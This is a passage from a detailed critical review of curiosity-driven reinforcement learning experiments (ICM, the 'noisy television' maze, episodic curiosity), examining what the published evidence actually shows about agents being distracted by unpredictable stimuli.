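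Oudeyer and colleagues state the general danger more strongly than this one comparison supports. They write that an error-maximising robot "will get stuck" in uncontrolled environments, and give the example of a robot that repeatedly runs fast into a wall because it can't predict the bounce. As they point out, the bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, so the prediction error comes from the robot's limited knowledge rather than true randomness. They didn't test this example, and their experiment with a physical robot, a Sony AIBO dog on a baby's play mat, had no error-maximising version.

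Tests of agents near random regions may exist from before 2007, because several groups had already built error-seeking agents. Oudeyer and colleagues list work by Thrun, Weng, Marshall and Barto, and Schmidhuber notes that Barto, Singh and their coworkers were still using raw prediction error as the reward in 2004 and 2005.

### Features that ignore the leaves

Keeping separate records for each region works when a few numbers describe the whole situation. An agent that sees through a camera almost never gets the same image twice and has no obvious way to sort images into regions. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. The 2007 robot is a counterexample, but the claim was fair enough for agents learning from images. They kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent had to predict.

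Their main example of how pixel prediction fails is leaves moving in a breeze. They also mention a television showing white noise, which they credit to Schmidhuber's 2010 retrospective. They think agents that count visits have the same problem, because every image of static is new.

Pathak and colleagues then sort everything that can change an observation into three classes: things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (their example is another driver's vehicle), and things it doesn't control and that can't affect it, such as the leaves. Good features for curiosity should cover the first two classes and ignore the third.

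To get such features, they train a network to infer the agent's action, a task known as *inverse dynamics*.

1. An encoder network turns the image before the action and the image after it into two lists of 288 numbers each, the features $\phi(x_t)$ and $\phi(x_{t+1})$.
2. The inverse model takes both lists and assigns a probability to each possible action. Its loss, $L_I$, is small when it gave the action actually taken a high probability.
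3. The forward model takes the first list and the action and predicts the second list. Its loss, $L_F$, is half the squared error.
4. Training reduces the weighted sum $(1-\beta)L_I + \beta L_F$, with $\beta = 0.2$. The agent's intrinsic reward is $\eta L_F$.

Pathak and colleagues named this system the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), and its features became known as inverse-dynamics features (IDF). When the agent turns left, the whole scene slides to the right, so representing the walls and corners helps identify the turn. The position of a leaf doesn't help, so the encoder isn't trained to represent it.

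An encoder that gains nothing by representing the leaves may still carry some trace of them from its random starting weights. The forward loss should help remove this trace if its training signal reaches the encoder, because the easiest way to predict the features is to drop whatever is unpredictable. The inverse loss stops the encoder from making prediction trivial by outputting the same numbers for every image. But the explanation Pathak and colleagues give relies only on the encoder's lack of incentive to represent the leaves.

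The method also handles the second class badly. The position of another driver's vehicle is no more useful for identifying the agent's own action than the position of a leaf, at least until the vehicle hits the agent. Inverse-dynamics training therefore does little to make the encoder represent the vehicle, although Pathak and colleagues wanted it included. The method actually separates things that help to identify the agent's action from things that don't.

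### Noise over 40% of the image

The test took place in VizDoom, a research platform based on the 3D shooting game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms joined by corridors. It could move forward, move left, move right or do nothing, and it saw greyscale images of 42 by 42 pixels. Finding the vest earned a reward of +1 and ended the episode, which otherwise ended after 2,100 steps.

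Pathak and colleagues used three versions of the task. In the "dense" version, the agent started at any of 17 places, some of them near the vest. In the "sparse" version, it always started in a room 270 steps from the vest by the best route, and in the "very sparse" version, 350 steps. The main agents all learned with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One had no curiosity, one had ICM, and one had *ICM-pixels*, which drops the inverse model and rewards errors in predicting the next image.

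Without noise, the agent with no curiosity scored 0% on the sparse task and the ICM agent scored 100%. ICM-pixels also solved it, about as quickly as ICM. On the very sparse task, ICM reached a perfect score in two of its three runs (66%), while ICM-pixels never found the vest in any of its three.

To test the effect of noise, Pathak and colleagues returned to the sparse task and replaced a fixed 40% of the image with white noise. They report that ICM again achieved a perfect score, though in the caption to their graph they write that it succeeded "most of the times". ICM-pixels did much worse than before, but they show its score only as a curve and give no number.

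The difference is unlikely to come from the noise making the maze harder to see, since both agents navigated by the same noisy images and ICM succeeded. The agent without curiosity couldn't have served as a control here because it scored zero even without the noise.

But the failure of ICM-pixels doesn't show that a distractor captured the agent, because the noise covered the same part of the image wherever the agent went and whatever it did. The agent couldn't see more noise by staying in a particular room.

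The noise could have caused the failure in at least two other ways. About 700 of the 1,764 pixels were noisy. If their values were independent and evenly spread between black and white, their total squared error would vary by only about 3% from one image to the next. The noise would then add a nearly constant bonus at every step. Finding the vest ends the episode and, if the learning algorithm treats that as the end of all reward, ends the bonuses too. At a discount of 0.99 per step, a bonus of more than 0.01 per step would be worth more than the vest. The agent would then do best to avoid the vest, and it would do equally well anywhere else in the maze.

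The other possibility is that the error from the noise masked the error from unfamiliar rooms, so the reward no longer guided the agent toward them. A separate check by Pathak and colleagues makes this plausible. On the sparse task without noise, they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers drawn from several distributions, and none of those agents reached the goal. They recorded only the task score, but telling the two explanations apart would have required recording intrinsic reward by location, or at least where the ICM-pixels agent spent its time.

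The 2017 test shows that noise hurt the pixel-predicting agent's performance, but it does not show that the agent was drawn to the noise or lingered on it. The test is better evidence for ICM than against pixel prediction, because it shows that inverse-dynamics features can filter out a large area of noise well enough for the agent to solve its task.

That success covers only noise that runs by itself. Pathak and colleagues make a broader claim, that their agent will receive "no rewards for reaching environmental states that are inherently unpredictable". The static in their test carried no information about the agent's actions, so the encoder lost nothing by dropping it. The 2007 toy would have been a harder test, because its random movements were evidence of which sound the robot had made. Nobody had yet tested these features on noise that the agent triggers. They failed such a test in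 August 2018, which used a television with a remote control. In October 2018 ICM was tested on self-running noise again, in the 3D environment DeepMind Lab.

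## August 2018: a television in a maze

Burda and colleagues published their large-scale study of curiosity on 13 August 2018. Near the end of the paper, they tested the thought experiment about the television by putting one in a simulated maze and giving the agent a button that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal every time. By October, other writers were citing the study when they described an agent that watches television forever.

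### Why the games were not enough

Most of the study concerns agents whose only reward was prediction error. Burda and colleagues tested them in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. They measured how well the agents played by the game score, which the agents never received. With inverse-dynamics features, the curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games, and with random features in 70%.

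A curious agent that pursued randomness should have done badly in at least some of these games. The researchers wrote, "We did not observe this effect in our experiments on games", so they designed an environment that would show it.

The games were an easy test, however, because they contained little for an agent to get stuck on. In *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, the OpenAI blog post that introduced RND, Burda and Edwards describe Atari games as fully deterministic unless the experimenter adds randomness. Even if an agent had got stuck, its score might not have shown it. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues attributed this to a weak link between score and exploration, or to inefficient exploration. That may be right, but an agent stuck on a hard-to-predict corner of the screen would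 also score low.

In Bowling, a distractor may even have helped the agent. The curious agent played better than agents trained directly on a clipped version of the score. In the OpenAI post, Burda and Edwards suggest that the flashing scoreboard after a strike attracted it. If so, the agent learned to bowl well because that was the only way to see the display.

In two-player Pong, a single network controlled both paddles, again with curiosity as its only reward. It learned to keep the ball in play, and the rallies eventually grew so long that they reached a limit in the emulator, the program that imitates the old games console. The emulator then began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions.

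This is a poor example of capture, although it looks like a noisy television that the agent found by itself. Once the emulator stops responding, no action can start or end the colours, so the agent isn't choosing to stay. There is also little reason to think that the long rallies were an attempt to reach the colours. The rallies were already growing before they hit the limit, and discounting shrinks distant rewards to almost nothing. At 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004. The colours might have encouraged the last stretch of a very long rally, but Burda and colleagues report that the colour change crashed the policy.

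### Nine rooms and a remote control

The maze has nine rooms and runs in Unity, a game engine with a toolkit for training agents in 3D scenes. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal. It can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It gets a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

In the maze without a television, PPO alone did not find the goal in any trial, so it had no reward to learn from. PPO with curiosity typically ended up reaching the goal every time, with either inverse-dynamics or random features.

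Burda and colleagues then added the television and a fifth action that changes the channel. Changing the channel from another room presumably doesn't change what the agent sees, so the agent has to stay where it can see the screen to benefit from the television. The maze is therefore a stricter version of the thought experiment than one in which a button changes the agent's view anywhere, and watching television would use up time the agent needs for the maze.

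"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" plots the task reward during training for both kinds of features, with and without the television. According to the paper, the television "drastically slows down learning", but with a long enough run the agents "do sometimes converge to getting the extrinsic reward consistently". The text doesn't give the number of extra steps needed, the final scores or the number of runs that recovered.

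The study uses three runs per curve by default, which makes "sometimes" hard to interpret. An average of 0.33 could mean that one run reached the goal every time and the other two never did, or that each run reached it a third of the time. The standard error would be 0.33 in the first case and zero in the second. Even without a television, agents only "typically" converged.

Three runs are also too few to establish a difference in how many runs eventually succeed. Even if all three runs without a television succeeded and all three with one failed, the result could be chance. If the television had no effect and three of the six runs succeeded, those three would all be the runs without a television one time in 20. The evidence for the slow-down is stronger, because it doesn't depend on counting successes and because Burda and colleagues report it without exempting either kind of feature.

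Outsiders can't easily check the curves. Burda and colleagues' code page offers raw scores for a comparison of Atari games and Mario, but none for the maze. The released environment code, in *wrappers.py* on GitHub, handles Atari, Mario, two-player Pong and simulated robot games, but not the Unity maze or the television. The file already records the rooms an agent visits in Montezuma's Revenge and the levels it reaches in Mario, so a counter for button presses would have been a small addition.

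### How the television gets into the features

Random features do not filter out the television. The network that computes them is never trained, so whatever appears on the screen affects them, and the effect is stronger when the screen fills more of the view. Inverse-dynamics features filtered out the static in 2017, but they do not filter out this television because the agent has a button that changes the channel. These features are trained to identify the agent's action from what it sees before and after, so they learn to encode changes on the screen.

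When the agent stands still in front of the television, doing nothing leaves the image unchanged, and pressing the button changes only the screen. The inverse model therefore needs information from the screen to predict which of the two actions the agent took.

Suppose the agent does each of these equally often. Without information from the screen, a network can do no better than give each action a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Detecting the change on the screen can bring this loss close to zero, so training pushes the features to include the screen.

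The forward model can then predict that a press will change the picture, but not which channel will appear. If the features record the channel, each press gives the agent new intrinsic reward.

The inverse model needs only to detect that the picture changed. If the network encodes one image at a time, its features must describe each picture well enough to compare it with another, so they include the random content. But Burda and colleagues gave their policy and forward model the latest four images together. From these, a network could in principle compute whether the newest picture differs from the one before and discard everything else about the screen. The action would perfectly predict that feature, so the television would no longer attract the agent.

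The inverse-dynamics task does not favour features that ignore the channel, because features that record it solve the task just as well. A network also starts with random weights, so it responds to the picture before it has learned anything. The slow-down suggests that the agents' features carried the random content, although the study includes no direct test of what they contained.

Burda and colleagues draw the general lesson in their introduction that an agent can reward itself without making progress when it is the source of the randomness. This limits the 2017 claim that an agent with these features would get no reward for reaching unpredictable states.

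### What might have slowed the agents down

The maze experiment is good evidence that adding this television and its button harms a curious agent's progress on the task. We need to rule out the other changes before concluding that the randomness caused the harm.

One is the extra action, which is a modest handicap. An untrained agent choosing evenly among five actions presses the button on a fifth of its steps, so it needs 25% more steps to make the same movements as an agent choosing among four. Burda and colleagues could have measured this effect in a maze with a fifth action that does nothing, but they report no such run.

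A more serious alternative is that the television slowed the agents because it showed many new pictures. A curious agent should stop to look at new pictures even when they come in a fixed order. To separate this effect from randomness, a control could use a television whose button steps through the same channels in the same order every time. The forward model could then learn the sequence, and the attraction would fade. If agents with this television had recovered quickly while agents with random channels stayed slow, randomness would clearly be the cause. The study didn't run this control. It also doesn't give the number of channels, which would help show how long the pictures could have stayed new.

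PPO alone couldn't serve as a control because it already scored zero without a television. An agent rewarded for reaching new positions in the maze would be a better comparison, since changing the channel doesn't move the agent.

Even if randomness was the cause, it could have acted in several ways. The television might have kept the agent at the screen before it first found the goal, drawn it back afterwards, or weakened its interest in the rest of the maze. Because Burda and colleagues rescale intrinsic reward by how much it varies, a television that increases the variation shrinks the reward for an unfamiliar room, even when the agent is nowhere near the screen. A curve of average task reward doesn't separate these possibilities. Data on when each run first reached the goal and on the intrinsic reward in each room would have helped.

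Still, the agents were probably drawn to the television, because the features very likely included the screen, the channels were random and the agents received reward for prediction error. The experiment doesn't show how much of the delay this attraction explains.

### Did the agents sit and watch?

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports what share of their steps the agents spent near the television or how many times they changed the channel. The evidence that they spent their time there comes from a video and an interview.

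The video evidence is a short clip, adapted from a video by Pathak, in the Google blog post *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018). According to the caption, the agent "gets stuck" when it encounters the television. The clip can show only that one agent stood there at one point in its training, not how often this happened or whether the same agent would have walked past the television after another million steps.

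The clip may also come from a different experiment. Both mazes, with and without the television, are among the 54 environments in which Burda and colleagues ran agents on curiosity alone, and their project page has a video of all 54 labelled "no reward, only curiosity". An agent in that condition gets no reward for reaching the goal, so its only reason to leave the television is to see unfamiliar rooms, which become familiar over time. If Pathak's clip shows such an agent, it illustrates the case where the theory predicts permanent watching, whereas the published curves come from agents that were rewarded for reaching the goal.

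A long run without task reward would have been the clearest test of whether the agent ever stops watching the television. The paper reports results without task reward for the games and the robots, but not for either maze.

Harri Edwards, who ran the experiment with others, gave the interview to the news site Quartz. The article describes the agent finding the television and flipping through channels. Edwards added that the agent could sometimes stop watching, but only when its surroundings seemed more interesting than the next thing on television. The account is second-hand and has no numbers, but Edwards's involvement makes it useful evidence that the agents watched the television and that some of them stopped.

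### Why some agents left

The runs that converged show that a noisy television doesn't always trap a curious agent for good. Burda and colleagues don't explain why these runs converged, but one likely reason is that the agents found the goal and it was worth more than the television, which can also happen in the earlier example with a goal 30 steps away.

The paper doesn't give the weight on intrinsic reward in the maze, so it's impossible to calculate whether reaching the goal was worth more than watching the television. When Burda and colleagues added task rewards in five Atari games, they didn't count rewards beyond the end of an episode. If they did the same in the maze, an agent that reached the goal gave up the rest of its viewing in that episode, which would have made the goal less attractive.

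Other settings made it easier for the agents to leave the television. Burda and colleagues trained the maze agents on stretches of 512 steps, instead of the 128 used in most of their experiments, so that the network could learn quickly from the sparse reward. For the same reason, they went over each batch of experience eight times, instead of three as in the first Atari and Mario experiments. A single lucky visit to the goal could therefore change the policy substantially. With settings less suited to rare rewards, the agents might have watched the television for longer.

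Edwards gives a different explanation, that the agent leaves because it is curious about somewhere else. The two explanations are compatible. The agent might leave to explore an unfamiliar room, reach the goal on one of these trips, and then keep coming back for the +1. But no published measurement shows whether this happened.

An agent that reaches the goal in every episode may still be distracted by the television. It might press the button a few times whenever it passes the screen, and its task reward would stay at 1 as long as it eventually reached the goal.

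### How "sometimes" became "forever"

Before giving their result, Burda and colleagues write that a television of this kind "should prove to be an irresistible attraction" to the agent. They then report that some agents eventually resisted it, and they conclude only that randomness can be a problem.

The Next Web's *Researchers gave AI curiosity and it played video games all day* (2018), published ten days after the paper, quotes the prediction about irresistible attraction and says the researchers were right, because there was "a significant dip in performance". That phrase describes the curves fairly, and is if anything milder than Burda and colleagues' "drastically". But a dip doesn't show that the television was irresistible, and the article leaves out the agents that recovered.

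In the Pong experiment, one agent controlled both paddles and received no reward for scoring, so there was no match to give up on. The same article nevertheless describes the long rallies as another example of distraction, in which two curious bots gave up on the match to see how long they could keep the ball going.

Quartz, which The Next Web credits as its source, put "forever" in its headline. In the article, the word describes the thought experiment, where an agent could get drawn into watching static forever. For the actual maze, the writer uses "irresistible" and then reports Edwards's remark about agents that got away, so a reader who finished the article would know that the headline didn't describe every agent.

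The claim entered the research literature in October, when Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) proposed a rival form of curiosity in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*. Their method rewards an agent for observations that are many steps away from those in its memory. They describe the maze experiment three times, and the strength of the claim varies. In the introduction, they write that the agent would be drawn to the television instead of looking for the goal, and that Burda and colleagues observed this. That's a reasonable reading, although the published measurements show only the delay. In the discussion, they write that the agent "could become a 'couch-potato'", which is also fair.

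The third version, in their results, is the inaccurate one: "Instead of moving, the agent learns to switch channels forever." No finite experiment could show this, and the one they cite suggests that at least some agents do not. The sentence also leaves out the slow learning that Burda and colleagues measured. It implies that the agent never reaches the goal, but Burda and colleagues describe agents that reach it late, or in some runs perhaps not at all.

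In the Google post of 24 October, Savinov and Lillicrap repeat the claim in the conditional, writing that the agent "would eventually stay in front of the TV forever" and neglect the valuable item it was supposed to find. This could be true of a thought experiment under the right assumptions, but they present it as the explanation of a danger that the large-scale study had shown, and put the clip of the stuck agent just above it. "Eventually" also reverses the order of events in the runs that converged, where the agents were slow at first and later collected the reward. The more rewarding the item is, the less likely the agent is to prefer the television after finding the item.

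Burda and Edwards were more careful about how often agents get stuck. In the OpenAI post, they write that the agent "sometimes gets trapped" and compare it to a gambler at a slot machine. But they don't mention the agents that recovered, and they say the television in the maze plays random channels without mentioning the agent's button.

Popular accounts leave out the button too. In Towards Data Science's *Curiosity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the television hangs on the wall of the maze and shows random images in rapid succession, and the agent ends up preferring it to exploring. But in the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested only a television that the agent operates. Inverse-dynamics features might well have filtered out a television that runs by itself, as they did the static in 2017.

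## October 2018: agents that fired at walls, and the word "procrastination"

Burda and colleagues had put a television in their maze to see whether it would cause trouble. Two months later, Savinov and colleagues reported similar trouble in mazes with no planted distractor. Their agents carried a gun that was no use for the task, and in the videos the agent trained with ICM kept firing it. Savinov and colleagues presented the firing as a weakness of prediction-error curiosity and proposed a replacement, *episodic curiosity*. But in the two hardest mazes, the agent that fired its gun collected at least as much task reward as an agent with no curiosity. It did far worse only when there was no task, and taking the gun away hardly changed that.

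### A reward for getting away from what is in memory

Episodic curiosity rewards the agent for an observation that would take several steps to reach from what it has already seen in the current episode. The method doesn't predict the future, but it has to estimate those distances from images.

1. An agent acting at random wanders through the mazes for 2.5 million steps. Two of its observations count as close if at most $k$ steps separate them, and as distant if the gap is several times larger. Training skips the pairs in between. In the main experiments $k$ was 5, about a third of a second of play.
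2. A neural network, the *reachability network*, learns from these pairs. Given two observations, it outputs a number near 1 if it judges them close and near 0 if it judges them distant.
3. The curious agent begins each episode with an empty memory that can hold 200 observations. At every step, the network compares the current observation with each one in memory, and the system condenses the results into a single similarity score $C$. The highest result would be the natural choice, but then one mistake by the network could cancel the reward. Savinov and colleagues use the 90th percentile instead.
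4. The agent receives the bonus

$$b = \alpha(\beta - C)$$

5. If the bonus is positive, the observation goes into memory. If the memory is full, it replaces a random entry.

The letters are unrelated to those in Schmidhuber's or Pathak's formulas. In the mazes described below, $\beta$ was 0.5 and $\alpha$ was 0.03, so the bonus ranged from −0.015 for a familiar view to +0.015 for a new one. The condition in the last step is necessary because the current view is always one step away from the previous one, so if the memory stored every view, none would ever count as new.

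### Why a shot or a channel change earns little

When the agent stands still and fires, the view after the shot is one step away from the view before it, however odd the flash looks, so $C$ should be close to 1 and the bonus close to −0.015. The network could learn this because its training data came from a random agent with the same actions, including firing. The data therefore contained many pairs of views from just before and just after a shot, all labelled as close. The same reasoning applies to a television with a remote control.

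Using the 90th percentile weakens the protection slightly. If the memory is full of observations from elsewhere, $C$ stays low until about a tenth of the entries, or 20 of them, resemble the current view. An agent that arrives somewhere new can therefore collect the bonus for roughly 20 steps, whether it fires or not. The total is at most 0.3, in mazes where a goal gives a reward of 10. Under prediction error, by contrast, the agent keeps earning reward for each shot as long as the forward model mispredicts the result.

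In the Google post, Savinov and Lillicrap give a second reason why a television should lose its appeal, which is that all the shows end up in memory. This works for a television with a limited number of channels. If the screen shows fresh static every time, no picture ever repeats, and the defence depends entirely on the network having learned that static doesn't make two places far apart. (Savinov and colleagues later tested their agents with both kinds of picture.)

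Savinov and Lillicrap also point out that the bonus penalises an agent for running in circles, because after the first lap it sees only what it remembers. Episodes in these mazes last equally long whatever the agent does, so making the bonus negative by subtracting a constant at every step doesn't change the best policy. The agent moves on because a new view earns up to 0.03 more per step than a stale one.

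### The mazes and the gun

The main experiments took place in DeepMind Lab, a 3D simulator that generates a maze with a new layout and wall textures for every episode. The agent has two minutes, or 1,800 steps, to reach a goal as often as it can. Each visit earns +10 and sends the agent to another random place in the same maze. In the "Sparse" version, the agent sometimes starts in the same room as the goal. "Very Sparse" forces a minimum distance between them, and "Sparse + Doors" adds doors that make the routes longer.

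The agent has nine actions. Eight move or turn it, and the ninth fires what Savinov and Lillicrap describe as a laser-like gadget. Savinov and colleagues used the simulator's standard set of actions, and they stress that they did not look for a set that would break ICM. This counts in the experiment's favour compared with the one from August 2018, in which the experimenters designed the television to attract the agent.

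The experiment compared four agents trained with PPO: one with no curiosity, one with ICM, one with episodic curiosity, and Grid Oracle, which has access to its coordinates and gets a reward for each new maze cell it enters. The earlier Unity maze experiment had no agent like Grid Oracle, whose reward is unaffected by anything that happens on a screen. Each agent was limited to 20 million steps, including, for episodic curiosity, the 2.5 million steps of random wandering.

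The researchers had re-implemented ICM themselves, so they first checked their code on the VizDoom maze that Pathak and colleagues had used. ICM reached a 100% success rate on all three versions of the task, though episodic curiosity reached that rate at least twice as fast. In that maze the agent could only move forward and turn, and the layout never changed.

In the DeepMind Lab settings "Very Sparse" and "Sparse + Doors", Savinov and colleagues saw the trained ICM agent fire until its ammunition ran out. They did not see the agent with episodic curiosity fire this dramatically, though they add that PPO's built-in push towards randomness could still make it fire occasionally.

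### What the scores show

The first three columns below give the average task reward per episode. The last two come from versions of "Sparse" with no task reward and measure how much of the maze the agent covered, using Grid Oracle's count of cells.

| Agent | Sparse | Very Sparse | Sparse + Doors | No task reward | No task reward, no fire action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 27.0 ± 5.1 | 8.6 ± 4.3 | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 191 ± 12 | 217 ± 19 |
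| PPO + ICM | 23.8 ± 2.8 | 11.2 ± 3.9 | 2.7 ± 0.2 | 72 ± 2 | 87 ± 3 |
| PPO + episodic curiosity | 26.2 ± 1.9 | 24.7 ± 2.2 | 8.5 ± 0.6 | 475 ± 8 | 492 ± 10 |
| PPO + Grid Oracle | 56.7 ± 1.3 | 54.3 ± 1.2 | 29.4 ± 0.5 | 796 ± 2 | 795 ± 3 |

Since a goal is worth 10, the ICM agent reached the goal about 1.1 times per episode in "Very Sparse", compared with 0.9 times for plain PPO and 2.5 times for episodic curiosity. In the maze with doors, it reached a goal in roughly one episode in four, compared with one in seven for plain PPO. So the ICM agent did no worse than an agent without curiosity in the two mazes where the researchers saw it firing, and it did clearly better in the one with doors.

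The difference in "Very Sparse" is harder to judge because the number of runs is unclear. The later version of the paper gives 30 random seeds, while an earlier version gives 10 runs for the same scores. If the ± figures describe the spread between runs, a gap of 2.6 is about 1.4 standard errors with 10 runs, which could easily be chance, and 2.5 with 30, which probably isn't. Either way, the scores show no sign that ICM made the agent worse at this task than it would have been with no curiosity.

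The exception is "Sparse", where ICM scored 23.8 and plain PPO 27.0. But a random walk often finds the goal in that maze, and even episodic curiosity didn't beat plain PPO there. In two other tasks, both with frequent rewards, adding ICM lowered the score by 8% in the first and by almost nothing in the second. Episodic curiosity lowered the score by 13% in the first, so the ICM agent's loss there is little evidence that it is especially drawn to firing.

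The ICM agent may have kept up with plain PPO, despite wasting time shooting, because limited ammunition, unlike a television's endless channels, could occupy it for only part of an episode. It then had the rest of its two minutes to explore. Plain PPO may also be a weak standard here. When it rarely finds a goal, it has little to learn from and acts more or less at random, so ICM could fire a good deal and still match it. Episodic curiosity's much higher score shows that a better reward was possible, but it and ICM differ in so many ways that we can't attribute the whole gap to shooting.

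### No task, and then no gun

Without a task reward, however, the ICM agent covered 72 cells, compared with 191 for plain PPO and 475 for episodic curiosity. Plain PPO receives no reward at all in this condition, so it essentially chooses actions at random, which is how Savinov and colleagues describe it in a similar experiment with a simulated ant. The ICM agent therefore explored less than half as much as an essentially random agent.

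This is much better evidence of dwelling than the task scores. A useless reward would have left the agent at about the random level, so to end up far below it, the agent must have learned something that kept it in place. The ICM agent's coverage also rose at first and then fell as training went on, as we would expect if the learnable parts of the mazes gradually stopped producing errors and some other source of error took over. In the videos from this condition, Savinov and colleagues found the firing even more prominent than before.

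Firing seemed the obvious cause of the ICM agent's low coverage, so they removed the fire action and trained the agents again. The ICM agent's coverage rose by 21%, from 72 cells to 87, and plain PPO's rose by 14%, from 191 to 217. An agent that chooses evenly among nine actions makes 12.5% more moves once firing is removed, which probably explains all of plain PPO's improvement. The ICM agent improved by a larger percentage, but the gap between the two agents widened from 119 cells to 130.

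Grid Oracle covered almost exactly the same area with and without the gun, so a fire action evidently doesn't hinder an agent that has a strong incentive to move.

So the ICM agent could get stuck without the gun. After watching the new videos, Savinov and colleagues suggested that the agent stays close to walls with varied textures because a single action changes its view the most there. Turning on the spot in front of a patterned wall replaces most of the image, whereas the same turn in the middle of a large room mainly shifts it sideways. They did not test this hypothesis. A maze with plain walls would have been an easy test. If the agent explored normally there, the textures would be the likely cause.

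Low coverage alone doesn't show that unpredictability was to blame, because two broken versions of episodic curiosity explored less than the ICM agent without receiving any reward for prediction errors. In one, Savinov and colleagues replaced the part of the reachability network that compares two observations with a much simpler formula. The network's accuracy fell from 93% to 78%, and the agent covered only 48 cells. In the other, they used a reachability network trained on a quite different task, in a single room instead of a maze, and coverage fell to 43 cells. Apparently, a poorly aimed reward of almost any kind can keep an agent in one spot. The case that prediction error did this to the ICM agent rests on the videos and on what we know about its reward formula.

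### Hard to predict, but not random

A shot is also a different kind of distractor from a television that jumps to a random channel. Savinov and Lillicrap concede that the result of tagging a wall should be predictable in theory, but they think predicting it is too hard in practice because it "apparently requires a deeper knowledge of physics" than a standard agent has. If they are right, the prediction error comes from the limits of the forward model. In the statistical decomposition given earlier, that error would be bias, whereas the error from a random channel is noise.

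As with the very long film in the earlier example, a larger forward model or more training might then end the attraction. Savinov and colleagues report no run with a stronger forward model or much longer training, so it is unclear whether the agents would have stopped firing if trained beyond 20 million steps.

The wall textures may come closer to real randomness. The simulator chooses new textures for each episode, so when a turn brings a new wall into view, even a perfect model couldn't predict its texture. But if the turn only reveals more of a pattern already on the screen, a good model could predict the rest. Which happened more often would depend on where the agent stood, and the paper doesn't report this.

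Savinov and colleagues are not consistent about this distinction. In their discussion they write that the persistent firing confirms what Burda and colleagues had observed with the television. It confirms the broader point that an agent rewarded for prediction error may settle on an action whose results its model can't predict, but nothing about random channels. They are more careful in a later supplement, which lists several separate reasons why prediction can be hard, including an insufficiently rich model and true randomness. The abstract's wording also changed from "unpredictable consequences" in the preprint to "hardly predictable consequences" in the version on the project page, *episodic curiosity*, and the second phrase describes the effects of firing a gun more accurately.

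### How far to trust the videos

The claim that the ICM agent spent its time firing comes from people watching recordings. The project page shows the trained agents for each task, with labels such as "PPO + ICM (baseline)", but neither the page nor the paper gives the number of shots or the share of time spent firing. We also don't know how many of the runs the researchers watched.

The researchers could easily have counted how often the agent fired, because firing is one of the nine actions it chooses from. A random agent would fire on 11% of its steps, which provides a baseline. The same count for the agent with episodic curiosity would have replaced "no such dramatic firing" with a number. For the wall-staring, they could have plotted how long the agent stood near each wall, since they already used its coordinates to compute coverage.

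I would still not dismiss the videos.

 

The coverage figures show, independently of the videos, that the ICM agent stayed in a small part of the maze. The firing was conspicuous enough that the researchers added a run without the fire action. The videos can't establish how much of the lost exploration was due to the gun, but that run suggests very little of it was.

ICM's settings are another reason for caution. Savinov and colleagues tuned every method on "Sparse" and used the same settings for all the other DeepMind Lab tasks. They chose "Sparse" because it was the one task where all the methods worked reasonably well, and they argue that tuning a method on a task where it fails would be unfair. But an agent without curiosity already does well on "Sparse", so the tuning could reveal little about how ICM behaves when goals are rare or absent.

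The tuned values were also far from those used in the VizDoom maze, where the weight on curiosity was 0.01 and reaching the goal counted for 5. In DeepMind Lab the weight was 0.55 and a goal counted for 10, so the same prediction error counted for about 27 times as much relative to a goal. The errors themselves may have been smaller, because their size depends on the features. The forward model's share of ICM's training loss was 0.96, up from the 0.2 Pathak and colleagues had used. That apparently left only 0.04 for the inverse-dynamics task, which is supposed to shape the features. An ICM agent with other settings might have fired less, or more.

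The weight on curiosity matters much less when there is no task reward to compete with it. That weight is therefore less likely to explain the poor coverage, though the balance between the two parts of ICM's loss could still have affected coverage.

### "Couch-potato" and "procrastination"

Savinov and colleagues use "couch-potato" in their abstract for a known problem of earlier work, in which an agent gratifies itself instantly through actions whose results it can't predict. "Procrastination" comes from the title of the Google post, in which Savinov and Lillicrap write that the behaviour resembles what a layperson would call procrastination. Both words describe how an agent looks on video, but neither has a definition that would let someone measure it, such as a minimum share of time at the distractor or a minimum loss of task reward.

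"Procrastination" also suggests that the agent is putting off something better, which fits the results poorly. The ICM agent's exploration collapsed in the condition with no task reward, where it had nothing to put off. It did have a task in "Very Sparse" and "Sparse + Doors", and there it collected at least as much reward as the agent with no curiosity.

"Procrastination" would be a fair word if firing kept the agent from reaching goals. Savinov and colleagues could have tested this by training the ICM agent on "Very Sparse" without the fire action, but they removed that action only in the condition with no task. A score well above 11.2 would have shown that firing had lowered the agent's score. Judging by what happened without a task, though, the agent might have stood in front of a wall instead.

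## October 2018: random images on the agent's own screen

In a supplement to the same paper, Savinov and colleagues tested a distractor that, unlike a gunshot's effects, was truly random. They covered a corner of the agent's view in the DeepMind Lab mazes with a "television". They also trained plain PPO with and without it, a comparison missing from the Unity maze experiment. On the "Sparse" task, plain PPO scored 57 to 69% lower with the television, even though it has no curiosity. The ICM agent scored 56 to 71% lower, so curiosity can't explain most of its loss.

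### A television that travels with the agent

The television fills the lower right quarter of the first-person view, wherever the agent goes. Savinov and colleagues built three versions:

- In "Image Action", the screen shows a picture of an animal. An extra action swaps it for a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30.
- In "Noise", every pixel on the screen takes a new random value at every step, whatever the agent does.
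- In "Noise Action", the static stays frozen until the agent uses the extra action, which brings up a new pattern.

None of the three versions can hold an agent in a particular place, because the images appear on the agent's own screen wherever it goes. With "Noise", the agent can't control how much of it it sees. The other two versions can waste an agent's time, since each press of the button takes a step the agent could have used to move. An agent that pressed constantly would stay wherever it happened to be in the maze.

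### The scores on "Sparse"

The table gives the average task reward per episode after 20 million steps, over 30 random seeds, with the standard deviation. "Offline" episodic curiosity is the version described earlier, which trains the reachability network before the policy. The "online" version trains both together. The Grid Oracle agent again gets a bonus for each new maze cell.

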